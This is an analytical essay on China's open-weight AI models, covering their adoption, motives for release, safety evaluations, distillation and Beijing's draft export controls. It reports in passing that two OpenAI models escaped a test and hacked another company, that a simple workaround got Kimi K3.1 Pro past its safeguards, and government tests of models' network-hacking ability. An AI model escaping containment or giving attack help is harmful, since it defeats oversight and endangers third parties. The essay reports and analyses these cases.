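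Large companies that don't sell AI services on Alibaba's scale provide another test. The food-delivery company Meituan and the phone maker Xiaomi both publish models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that Xiaomi's accounted for 27% of open-model use on the marketplace OpenRouter in January 2026. Both companies are rich but had few customers for AI models to lose, so the commercial reading predicts their releases. The export-control reading could also explain them if both companies were short of chips, which is possible.

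The commercial reading explains the releases somewhat better than the export-control reading does. The two explain the differences between companies about equally well, but the commercial reading better explains the policy changes in 2025 and 2026.

### How widely the models have spread

Publishing the models has certainly won users, although the most impressive figures are the least reliable. Among about 1,500 open language models that Lambert and Brand tracked on Hugging Face, total downloads of Chinese models passed those of American ones in the summer of 2025. By March 2026 they had reached 1.15 billion, compared with 723 million for American models. Qwen accounted for about four fifths of the Chinese total.

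Download counts don't measure how many people use a model. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, including those from automated tests that repeatedly fetch the same small model. A company that downloads a model once and serves millions of people with it counts only once. Counts also differ between sources. Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, reported 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months, or 500 million a month. Lambert and Brand counted 154 million in February 2026, even though that was a very strong month. They left out several kinds of model, such as image generators, which may explain some of the difference.

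About three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Among large models, American ones have done surprisingly well. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had 17 to 20 times the downloads that Lambert and Brand set as a target for their size, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-4.7 fell short of theirs. Qwen's popularity is therefore mostly evidence about small models, which a developer racing to superintelligence would not choose to build.

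Derivatives, the versions of a model that other people make by training it further, are stronger evidence of commitment to a model than downloads. The share of new derivatives built on Chinese models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. Nearly all of these were based on Qwen.

On OpenRouter, which measures how much text models process, Chinese models' share of open-model use rose from 3% to over 70% in fourteen months. However, closed models handled nearly 80% of all use on OpenRouter, according to MIT Sloan's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?* (2026). Chinese open models therefore handled about 14% of the total. Another study, which Kotasthane and colleagues cite, put the Chinese share of all use at nearly 30% by late 2025, probably because it measured a different period. OpenRouter's customers are also mainly software developers. The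 American lead was far larger among the general public. In August 2025, American models received 93% of visits to the websites of leading American and Chinese models, according to a RAND estimate that Luong cites.

For *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Dunivin searched 21 million research articles for signs that researchers had used a language model in their work. Papers that relied on a single family of models are the most revealing, since their authors had to choose one. In the first half of 2026, 44% of these papers used OpenAI's GPT models and 22% used Qwen. Much of Qwen's use was in China. After adjusting for other differences, Dunivin estimated that 37% of papers with a Chinese institution used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9% of papers with no visible link to China. Moonshot's Kimi appeared in only 19 of about 16,000 papers.

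The House committees obtained the most concrete evidence by asking American companies directly. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American servers, where they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts. DoorDash, a food-delivery company, has used 25 families of Chinese models. Anysphere built Composer 2, the flagship model of its coding tool Cursor, on a base model from Moonshot, but this became public only when an outside developer recognised the base model.

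Airbnb and DoorDash have paid the Chinese developers nothing, and they wouldn't have to pay even under Moonshot's stricter licence for K3. Moonshot didn't even get publicity from Anysphere at first, because Anysphere didn't disclose that it was using Moonshot's model. The commercial explanation describes what companies hope to gain, but they may not gain it. This also helps explain why Alibaba and MiniMax have started to ask for more.

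### Do open models help Chinese industry?

In *Two Loops*, written for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Luong sees a larger benefit for the country as a whole, arising from two cycles that Luong thinks reinforce each other. In the digital cycle, developers build on each other's published models. ByteDance, for example, adapted one of Alibaba's Qwen models to describe videos, and the result became the most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025. In the physical cycle, factories, warehouses and robot makers use the models and collect data that can improve later models.

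Luong describes a factory in Guangdong that used data from high-definition cameras to improve its quality inspections. The factory cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved more than a million yuan (about $140,000) a year. Such work needs a small model and fairly ordinary chips, so American controls on the most advanced chips hardly affect it. Luong concludes that Washington is trying to slow the digital cycle while China pulls ahead through the physical one.

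A free model clearly lowers the cost of this kind of automation, but it is less clear that the developer gets data back. Open weights appeal to factories partly because they can keep their records to themselves, and Alibaba learns nothing from a factory's experience unless the factory shares them. Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie complained in April 2025 that China's high-quality data were "fragmented and scattered". The government has since promoted shared datasets and data exchange platforms, but Luong offers little evidence that they have improved the leading models. Microsoft estimated that 16% of people in China used AI in late 2025, compared with 28% in the United States, though its data for China were weaker.

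The argument gives Beijing a good reason to support open models at home. It doesn't explain why companies publish them worldwide, or why they publish models as large as Kimi K3, which is larger than a factory in Guangdong needs. Kotasthane and colleagues also read Luong as concluding that openness is a coherent doctrine and not an adaptation to chip controls, but Luong leaves that question open.

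### Influence in developing countries

The case for publishing worldwide is partly diplomatic. Most developing countries can't afford to train a leading model. If one is published, they can adapt it to their own languages and don't have to depend on an American company. Premier Li Qiang told a World Economic Forum meeting in 2025 that China was willing to share its technology with the world.

China has tried to build an institution around this offer. In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping announced the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with 29 countries, and promised 5,000 places on AI training courses for developing countries. Kotasthane and colleagues regard this as the clearest expression of the prestige motive. They expect China eventually to offer WAICO's members better access than other countries, including technical support, help with adapting models and partnerships to supply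 computing power. This is not yet policy, but it would let China use access to its models as a bargaining tool.

Low cost may attract more users than diplomacy does. Kotasthane and colleagues cite a July 2026 report that Indian companies were switching to Chinese models, with one investor saying start-ups were cutting their costs by "an order of magnitude". These companies could have chosen the models without any interest in China's foreign policy.

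American critics worry that users will come to depend on popular Chinese models. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues in a June 2026 report (CNAS (2026)) that widespread use of these models gives the Communist Party leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". The House committees compare the models with Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees fear that AI models will be even harder to remove, because companies can rename them and build them into other products without disclosing where they came from.

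The committees cite the State Council's "AI+" opinions as evidence that China seeks this dependence, along with researchers at a state academy who recommended combining cheap exports with ties that users would find hard to break. Both are fair evidence of what some officials and advisers want now. But the leading start-ups had begun to publish their best models before the opinions came out, so the opinions can't be the original reason for the releases.

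Open weights are also poorly suited to gaining power over customers, because nobody can recall them. If Beijing banned all future releases, Airbnb could keep using its current version of Qwen to answer guests. Customers would lose only the improvements they expected from later versions, and they could switch to another developer. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one deeply embedded Chinese model might take six months, but it could drop most of the others almost immediately.

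China's leverage therefore depends on how soon someone else could supply an equally good model. Kotasthane and colleagues think that withholding models would give Beijing real bargaining power if developers in other countries needed 12 to 18 months to match them, but very little if they needed only a few months. On Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model was about three months behind the best Chinese one in early December 2026.

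## Do the releases show a race to superintelligence?

The race-first reading holds that some Chinese companies are trying to build superintelligence, an AI that surpasses people at nearly everything, and that their open releases show how little they or Beijing want to slow down. A company can win customers abroad, and a government can win influence, without anyone building such a system. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) describes an argument often heard in discussions of AI safety, that America must slow down, that it can't unless China does, and that China won't. Establishing that China won't slow down requires something like the race-first reading.

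The argument that the releases show a race is roughly as follows. The founders of China's leading AI companies say they want AGI or something beyond it. Their companies publish models close to the American frontier, often within days of launching them and with weak protection against misuse, and the government allows this although it could stop them. People who feared what they were building would test it for longer and keep the weights private, so the companies and the officials can't be very afraid.

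Several people have made parts of this case. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Chinese companies are more committed to AGI than most people believe, though he admitted to being "an outlier". In *Breakthroughs in Chinese AI models threaten U.S. lead in tech race*, the Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar told Bennett and Hudgins of a common worry that Chinese models are nearly as powerful as American ones but "not nearly as safe". Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment summarised for Thompson the view of the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that a China with superintelligence could wreck US cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep America permanently subservient.

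### What the founders say they are building

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has consistently said that his goal is AGI. In the 2024 interview that ChinaTalk translated, he explained why DeepSeek designed its own model architecture when most Chinese companies copied Meta's. Copying made sense for a company that wanted to launch apps quickly, he said, "but our destination is AGI".

Liang was more specific with investors in May 2026, if the leaked and unconfirmed transcript is accurate. In the English excerpts in The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, he says DeepSeek now wants each new model to be useful to the company's own researchers first. A model that speeds up their work helps them build its successor sooner, and he calls this the fastest route to AGI. The full version of this process, in which each AI builds a better one, is known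 as recursive self-improvement. Liang sees no ceiling yet to what larger language models can do. But he also says that AI so far helps only when working with people, and that nobody has found a way for a model to keep learning after its training.

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has set a higher target. In a speech at the company's cloud conference in September 2025, Wu called AGI inevitable and predicted that AI would go on to surpass human intelligence (full text in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*). In the last of three stages, which Wu called "self-iteration", models would learn from raw data about the physical world, build their own training systems and redesign themselves. ChinaTalk's *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled* (2025) described the speech as the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence. Zhang (2025) reported that Wu outlined similar stages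 at a state-run internet conference that November.

Wu was also promoting Alibaba's cloud business to potential customers. He predicted that only five or six "super AI clouds" would remain in the world and presented Alibaba's as a contender. Still, Alibaba had committed 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) over three years to AI infrastructure, so the speech was more than marketing. Wu did not mention any of the dangers of superintelligence.

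Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) co-founder Tang Jie has tied a similar goal to a research plan. In July 2026 Tang wrote to employees about a two-year "Touch High" programme, according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026). Z.ai will concentrate its resources on long tasks, systems of autonomous agents, models that train themselves completely, and safety governance, according to 字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026). The company had just raised HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion) by selling new shares, and intends to spend it all by the end of 2027.

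By September Tang was describing a small working example of recursive self-improvement. Yicai's *智谱创始人唐杰：递归式自我改进最小循环已出现* (2026) reported that an agent running on GLM-5.3 had done most of the work of getting a smaller model to run on Chinese chips. The job took two weeks and made the system 3.2 times as fast. The tasks came with automatic checks, so each one the agent completed could help train the next model. Tang said full self-improvement was still far away. That month, researchers from Chinese universities and technology companies published "The Last AI Built by Humans", a five-stage plan for reaching it, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026).

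Other executives are more guarded. Reuters' *Partial superintelligence by 2030?* (2025) reported that Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, thought superintelligence was too vague to put a date on and expected AI to surpass people only in some respects by 2030. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) suspects that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. That seems roughly right, with Wu as the main exception.

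The claim about ambition is well supported for DeepSeek and Z.ai, where the founders' goals shape the researchers' work. It is weaker for Alibaba, where the goal of superintelligence also helps sell servers. Chorzempa says Moonshot's stated goals are AGI and globalisation, the latter a commercial aim.

### How safe are the models they publish?

The most detailed public evidence on safeguards comes from UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testing institutes. They jointly evaluated Kimi K3's hacking ability and published the results four days before Moonshot released the weights.

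One part of the evaluation used ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, or exploit, and gets credit for the stages it reaches. The final stage is running any code on the target. The other part was a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack on it takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The US average on ExploitBench comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

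| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Flaws that led to full control of the target, out of 41 | – | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in 10 attempts | – | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

K3 was therefore much weaker than the American models, but a model that completes one attack in ten can still do harm, because an attacker can try again. If K3's true success rate is 10%, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A real network would be harder to attack than the simulated one, which had no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

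The evaluators also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks. They had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, so the tests don't compare the two sets of safeguards. The public versions of the American models have safeguards on. UK AISI warns that because open models trail by only a few months, defenders have little time with each new level of ability before anyone can download a similar model without the same protections.

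Moonshot's next model, K3.1 Pro, did better on direct requests. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that it gave harmful help in response to only 0.3% of direct requests about chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A simple workaround raised the figure to as much as 99.4%.

Chinese developers do put effort into controlling some kinds of output. CAISI found that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was heavily censored in Chinese, at rates similar to the most censored Chinese model it had tested. The model was relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Chinese regulators enforce political limits at home, and developers comply where regulators monitor them. This suggests that weak safeguards against hacking are partly due to what the state has asked for, though censoring political content is probably also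 easier than stopping a determined hacker.

The safety record is improving a little. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of security testing, and Moonshot removed hacking data from K3.1 Pro's training. In a letter to staff, Tang listed safety governance among Z.ai's four priorities. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that Tang also warned in November that self-improving systems could make human oversight harder. The delay is stronger evidence than the letter, which is only a promise, because Z.ai gave up an earlier release to do the testing.

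A developer may also publish a strong model because it thinks publishing is safe. Tang argued in July that security comes from openness rather than barriers (Popa, 2026, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted an open letter that made much the same claim, and Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI signed it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied that broad access might well help attackers more than defenders (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). Huang sells the chips that open models run on and Amodei sells a closed model, so neither is neutral. But American companies disagree about this too, and believing that openness is safe is hardly a sign of racing for China.

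Keeping the weights private does not guarantee that a company is careful, either. The day before PBS broadcast Ramkumar's interview, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test and hacked another company. We would expect weak safety work from racing companies, but also from companies hurrying to win customers or ones that considered their models too weak to do much damage. K3 did not take full control in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, so the last explanation is reasonable for July 2026, though it will become less reasonable as the models improve.

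### Would a company in such a race publish?

A company racing to be first would normally hide its methods. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that Moonshot released K3's weights together with tools for running the model efficiently and reliably. Anyone could use them, including American laboratories. But Moonshot is a follower, so it gave up little by sharing them.

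Market position is a much better predictor than ambition of which companies publish their model weights. The companies that talk most about AGI are not the most open. On the day Wu gave the superintelligence speech, Alibaba launched Qwen3-Max, its strongest model, without releasing the weights. Wu also promised in that speech to make Qwen the "Android" of AI, a free system that would run on everyone's devices, which is a plan for market share. ByteDance describes models that simulate the physical world as one path to AGI, and it keeps its best models closed, as do OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepSeek and Z.ai have the same ambition and publish their weights.

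A better argument for the race-first reading is that when outside hosts serve a published model's users, a company that believes AI can improve itself can spend more of its own computing power on research. This is plausible for a start-up, but the argument depends on the chip shortage.

Open releases can also speed up a race to superintelligence, even if the companies that made them only wanted customers. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, reported early signs that K3 could do AI research. Once the weights of such a model are public, any laboratory can use it for research, and nobody can withdraw it. That helps followers a lot, though it adds little for the American leaders, which have better models. The number of groups close to the frontier therefore grows, and an agreement to slow down has to cover more of them.

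How the companies use their time and money is better evidence of what they want than the weights are. DeepSeek puts most of its resources into what Liang calls the "main quest" of AGI and neglects its consumer products. Yet ChinaTalk's analysis of the leaked minutes observed that DeepSeek's researchers rarely work overtime, choose their own projects for about half their working hours, and have a boss who doesn't sound as if he is racing against time. The dangers of AGI never came up in the four-hour discussion. Liang seems to want AGI very much, but he doesn't seem worried about it or in a great hurry. That ought to concern anyone who hopes DeepSeek will choose restraint, though the company shows less urgency than the word "race" suggests.

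### What would reliance on American models mean?

Many Americans believe that Chinese companies keep up mainly by distilling American models. Ramkumar told PBS that the newest Chinese models were developed using distillation. Anthropic argued in a May 2026 report, which Fudan University summarises, that distillation, overseas computing and gaps in the export controls could let Chinese laboratories get within a few months of American ones.

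The distillation accusations come mostly from competitors and officials, but some of the evidence fits them. According to one source, Z.ai's GLM-5.5 was late partly because American companies had got better at blocking distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did so badly on the hardest hacking tasks. A model trained on another model's answers learns best where those answers are plentiful, and safeguards on the public versions of American models should make detailed answers about advanced exploits scarce. Clark also found K3 brittle in places, despite its very high scores on standard tests.

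Liang told investors that DeepSeek was behind mainly in high-quality labelled data, the worked examples that people prepare for a model to learn from. He said half of its core researchers were busy producing these examples. DeepSeek wouldn't use them this way if it could copy everything it needed from American models.

How much it matters depends on how much of the follower's progress comes from copying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader improves by 10 points a month. The follower gains 4 points a month from its own research and also copies a tenth of whatever gap remains:

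follower's monthly gain = 4 + 0.1 × gap.

The gap settles at 60 points, or six months, because at that distance the follower also gains 10 points a month. Several things could then happen:

- If the leader halves its pace to 5 points a month, the gap shrinks towards 10 points and the follower slows to 5 as well.
- If the leader stops, the follower catches up in about nine months and then carries on at 4 points a month.
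- If the leader keeps going and blocks all copying, the gap grows by 6 points a month and reaches about 13 months after a year.

Heavy Chinese reliance on distillation weakens the claim that an American slowdown would give China the lead, because a modest slowdown would slow China too. A complete halt would not be safe for long, since China also does its own research. Heavy reliance also means that the United States could widen its lead by protecting its models better, one of the measures Amodei prefers to a ban on Chinese models.

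Distillation is a good way for a Chinese company to stay close to the leading American models, but it is unlikely to put the company ahead of them. A company that depended on it would need those models to keep improving and remain accessible, so it could hardly plan to reach superintelligence first. Heavy investment in research that copying can't replace would be better evidence of such a plan. Z.ai's programme for self-training models might turn out to be an example.

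Chinese officials evidently think Chinese models are now worth copying. When the commerce ministry discussed export controls with AI companies in 2026, it also considered tougher criminal penalties for distilling Chinese models, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026). Such penalties would be hard to reconcile with publishing the weights, because anyone can run a downloaded model and train another model on its answers without the developer seeing it.

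### Is Beijing racing?

China's leadership might not want superintelligence even if every founder did. The Wire China rejects the story of a race to AGI and attributes much of it to Americans, including think tanks that want a Manhattan Project for AGI. Sheehan told Thompson that Xi Jinping cares about AI more than any other technology, but as a way to improve a huge number of industries. Sheehan also said that China's leaders, unlike people in America, don't judge each new development by whether it means AGI is close.

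Others have reached similar conclusions. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, thinks Beijing seeks dominance by getting the whole world to use its cheap, open models, because the country with the most powerful model may not be the dominant one. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites Selina Xu and former Google chief Eric Schmidt, who argue that AGI distracts American companies while China pursues near-term uses. An introduction to Di's essay *China's AI Strategy* also describes the leadership as pragmatic so far, but calls Xi's faith that AI can fix all of China's problems no less "messianic" than America's pursuit of superintelligence. A government's strong interest in AI does not necessarily imply an interest in superintelligence.

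These writers work largely from the same speeches and plans, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents the older evidence as a debate between a believer and a sceptic. The believer points to the 2014 state semiconductor funds and the 2017 goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The sceptic replies that Beijing was then mostly interested in facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and factory automation. The sceptic's argument is stronger, because a country can lead in all of those fields without AGI.

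The newer evidence is harder to dismiss. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, writing in ChinaTalk, calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". In 2017 the Chinese term for AGI could simply mean AI with many uses. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 lists AGI separately from general-purpose models, so the term now seems to mean what it does in Silicon Valley. In April 2025 the Politburo invited Zheng Nanning, a professor who associates AGI with machines that act in and adapt to the physical world, to brief a study session chaired by Xi. Qian finds that parts of the new plan closely follow what such scientists had been saying for a year or two.

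Their idea of AGI differs from the American one. Many of them expect human-level intelligence to come from robots and other machines that learn by acting in the world, which is slower than software improving software. Qian thinks this view partly reflects China's many factories and few advanced chips. This focus on machines also means a Chinese push for AGI might look like industrial policy to an American observer.

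Qian's most important objection is that companies can build self-improving AI without a policy on it. MiniMax, which its peers regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute built a system that discovered more than 100 new model designs in two days, and described it in the language of the government's "AI+" programme. Neither announced a race to superintelligence, which limits how much we can infer from official silence on the subject and how much that silence should reassure us.

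If Beijing wanted to win a race, it would probably treat its companies differently. It could merge laboratories or give most of the chips to one of them. Liang complained to investors that China has far too many companies building the same thing, while America concentrates its resources in about three. He expects the market to reduce the number, and says the government won't give DeepSeek a cent. ChinaTalk warns against taking that remark literally, given how much power the party has over a small company. But China's resources remain spread across many companies.

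China's leaders might also think there is less to win than Bessent does. Sheehan told Thompson that nuclear experts find it very hard to believe superintelligence would suddenly put one country in permanent control of another. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that there is no finish line, and that rivals would copy whatever the leader built, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb four years after the first American one. Sheehan does accept that the two countries face a real prisoner's dilemma, in which each fears slowing down alone. That fear can keep a race going even if neither country expects a decisive victory.

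Beijing may also tolerate open releases because China is behind. Chinese experts have told Webster that if advanced AI turns out to be dangerous in some unexpected way, the Americans will probably find out first. Officials may believe they can watch what goes wrong, then block a release or require safeguards in time. Chorzempa heard that Chinese companies similarly expect to borrow American solutions to alignment and security problems. This attitude is complacent, but it is different from wanting to win at any cost. It also depends on China being far enough behind to have time to react. Six months might be enough for a government, but K3.1 Pro's weights came out only about two months after a closed model reached the same level.

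The leadership's aims could also change as the models improve. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said in December 2025 that it was fortunate China didn't yet take AGI very seriously, because a country that comes late to an idea has to spend more to catch up and may do something dangerous. There are signs that Beijing is starting to take notice. China Daily has printed an interview with the AI ethicist Zeng Yi, who wants safety to come first and asks what would happen if a superintelligence were "super-malevolent". On 16 November 2026 the party's journal *Qiushi* warned that, in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that conflict with people's and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

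Lee (2026) recounts in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that *Qiushi* did not call for slowing down, and that two months earlier China's foreign ministry had dismissed American proposals to do so as "fearmongering". If China's leaders came to believe the journal's warning, they might hold their companies back, or they might decide that China should be the first to develop such a dangerous technology.

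## What did Beijing do as the models grew more powerful?

When *Qiushi* warned of an intelligence explosion in November 2026, Chinese officials had already spent months working out which AI technologies companies should be free to export. Open releases continued throughout. But since 16 October, companies have had to report the most powerful models to the government before publishing them. Draft rules would also require a licence, though an easy one to get.

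### Tiers for open models

In May 2026, the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court held a roundtable that discussed open-source AI. According to Cheung and Wang, Gu Lingyun of Peking University worried that once people alter a model's files and pass them on, neither the developer nor the regulator can track where they go. Gu did not oppose open weights, and called them "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty".

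Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed sorting open-source technology by how sensitive it is. Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would only have to file with a regulator. Strategic and frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Core technology that bears on national security would normally stay closed or be shared only within strict limits.

Several legal scholars had already argued for tiers. Huang Li, whose research is part of a major state-funded project, wants a blunter rule, with a list of models whose weights nobody may publish. The list would cover any model that could help someone work out how to make the components of a biological or chemical weapon, or find weaknesses in computer systems. Read literally, the part about computer systems would already cover Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

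These proposals came from academics and had no legal force. But by late July, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining the idea of tiers to a general audience, which suggests that officials liked it.

Some people in the industry thought the worry was overdone. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang in July that publishing the weights changes little. The engineer argued that most people lack the computing power to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China, and that the United States, which has enough, already has better models. The argument is fair for governments but weaker for criminals, because at November's rental prices, enough chips to run a copy of K3 cost only about $58 an hour.

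### The talks of July 2026

In June a US order briefly cut foreign users off from Anthropic's top models. Officials in Beijing could have concluded that anyone who relies on a foreign closed model can lose it overnight, which is an argument for open weights. They could also have concluded that a government can grant or withhold access to a model.

By early July the commerce ministry, MOFCOM, which administers China's export controls, was discussing limits of its own with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. According to Reuters reporting summarised in *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026), they discussed restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, open and closed, including unreleased ones. They also discussed making it a national security offence to leak or steal the technology.

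The choice of companies suggests that open weights were only part of the concern. ByteDance kept its best models closed, and at that point Alibaba did too. Of the three, only Z.ai published its best work. Its GLM-5.2 led analysts to predict tighter regulation, Shen (2026) reported in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 nine days after the Reuters report. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) cites a Financial Times report of 21 July that the ministry was also consulting chip companies. The headline of Yang (2026), *China weighs stricter AI and chip export curbs after Kimi K3 benchmark win*, connects the plans to K3's success. K3 may have added urgency, but it can't have been the original reason, because the talks began before its launch and Yuyuan Tantian later said that officials had begun work on the rules in the first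 half of the year.

The government still let Moonshot publish K3's weights on 27 July, during these consultations. Dean Ball, by then at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed it. Xi Jinping had praised open source ten days earlier, so a sudden ban would have been awkward. It would also have been premature if Webster was right in August that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness against control.

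### People, money and takeovers

Liang Wenfeng considers DeepSeek's know-how its real protection, and publishing a model's weights does not give that away. A foreign company could get the know-how by hiring the team or buying the business. Beijing has been stricter about such transfers than about the release of weights.

The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, for fear that they might give away confidential information. In April 2026 the state planning agency told Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, an AI agent start-up with Chinese founders, according to a headline in Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). In July officials discussed limits on who may fund Chinese AI start-ups and, according to Yang, on foreign acquisitions of advanced technology start-ups.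 Yang wrote that the measures could appear in the next revision of China's export control catalogue.

The temporary rules of October included the acquisition rule in a modest form. A company must register with the ministry when ownership or actual control of a listed technology passes to a foreign party. A foreign takeover therefore counts as an export even if the engineers and their computers stay in China.

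Beijing used the catalogue this way in August 2020, when the ministries added recommendation algorithms to it while Washington was trying to force a sale of TikTok. ByteDance then needed a licence to sell TikTok's algorithm abroad, which gave Beijing a say in any deal.

### The draft catalogue of 16 October

China keeps a list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed 40 additions in MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) and invited comments until 15 November. Of the 40, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The ministries would ban exports of 14 and require licences for the other 26.

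An annex gives the technical definitions, and Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) goes through it item by item. The table lists the main AI entries. The entries on data and on agents for sensitive uses also draw on Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) and Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026).

| Technology | What brings it onto the list | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| The most powerful models | At least 10^26 training operations, or at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten | Licence |
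| Models trained on "important data" and offered as a service | Any size | Licence |
| Models trained on "core data" and offered as a service | Any size | Ban |
| Advanced agents | Breaking a task into 20 steps, running 60 agents at once, using 200 tools | Licence |
| High-performance agents for sensitive uses | Made mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Ban |
| Generating and mutating malicious code with AI | – | Ban |
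| Finding software flaws with AI | – | Licence |
| AI chip design | 14 nanometres or finer, or advanced packaging | Licence |
| Computing clusters | More than 10,000 accelerators | Licence |

The reported thresholds for models are right, and a model needs to meet only one of the three. Token Runner takes all three from the annex, and Caixin's report confirms the 2-trillion-parameter limit. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) gives the same three figures from Yuyuan Tantian's account.

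The top-ten test is the oddest, because the ministries define it by a model's rank on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export. A company could therefore need a licence for a model in March but not in June, if a few rivals had released better ones by then. Rankings also differ between evaluations, as K3.1 Pro's did, so the ministries will have to say which evaluations count or let each company choose.

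The ban on exporting models trained on core data is also real. China's 2021 Data Security Law defines "core data" as information that bears on national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. A start-up that trains on public web pages is unlikely to hold any. A company that builds a model for the power grid or the armed forces might, but it would be unlikely to have planned to release that model on Hugging Face. So the ban probably prevents very few open releases.

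Agents for defence and government work are in a similar position. The entry on malicious code could matter much more, depending on how officials read it. If they apply it to any model that can write and disguise malicious software, it would cover many of the best coding models. A narrower reading, limited to tools built for that purpose, would affect almost nobody who publishes general models.

### Which models cross the thresholds?

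The number of operations used in training a model can be estimated from its size and the amount of text it learned from. Each token of text takes about six operations for every active parameter, two to run the text through the model and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. DeepSeek V3 has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

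That is about 3% of the 10^26 threshold. V3 has 671 billion total parameters, about a third of the 2 trillion allowed. If DeepSeek released a model like V3 today, it would need a licence only if the model ranked among the world's ten best, which is very unlikely for a model from 2024.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it crosses the threshold for size. It may not cross the one for computing. With 104 billion active parameters, it would reach 10^26 operations only after

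10^26 ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 160 trillion tokens,

or about eleven times as much text as V3. Long post-training adds to the total, but K3 could still fall well short. For mixture-of-experts models like these, the size threshold will probably apply sooner than the computing threshold does. (This assumes that the ministries mean total parameters. If they meant active ones, 2 trillion would be about twenty times K3's figure.)

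The date of a release matters as much as the size of the model, because technology that is already public is exempt.

| Model | Total parameters | Weights published | Position under the October proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 671B | Dec 2024 | Exempt, already public |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6T | Apr 2026 | Exempt, already public |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8T | Jul 2026 | Over the size threshold, but exempt because already public |
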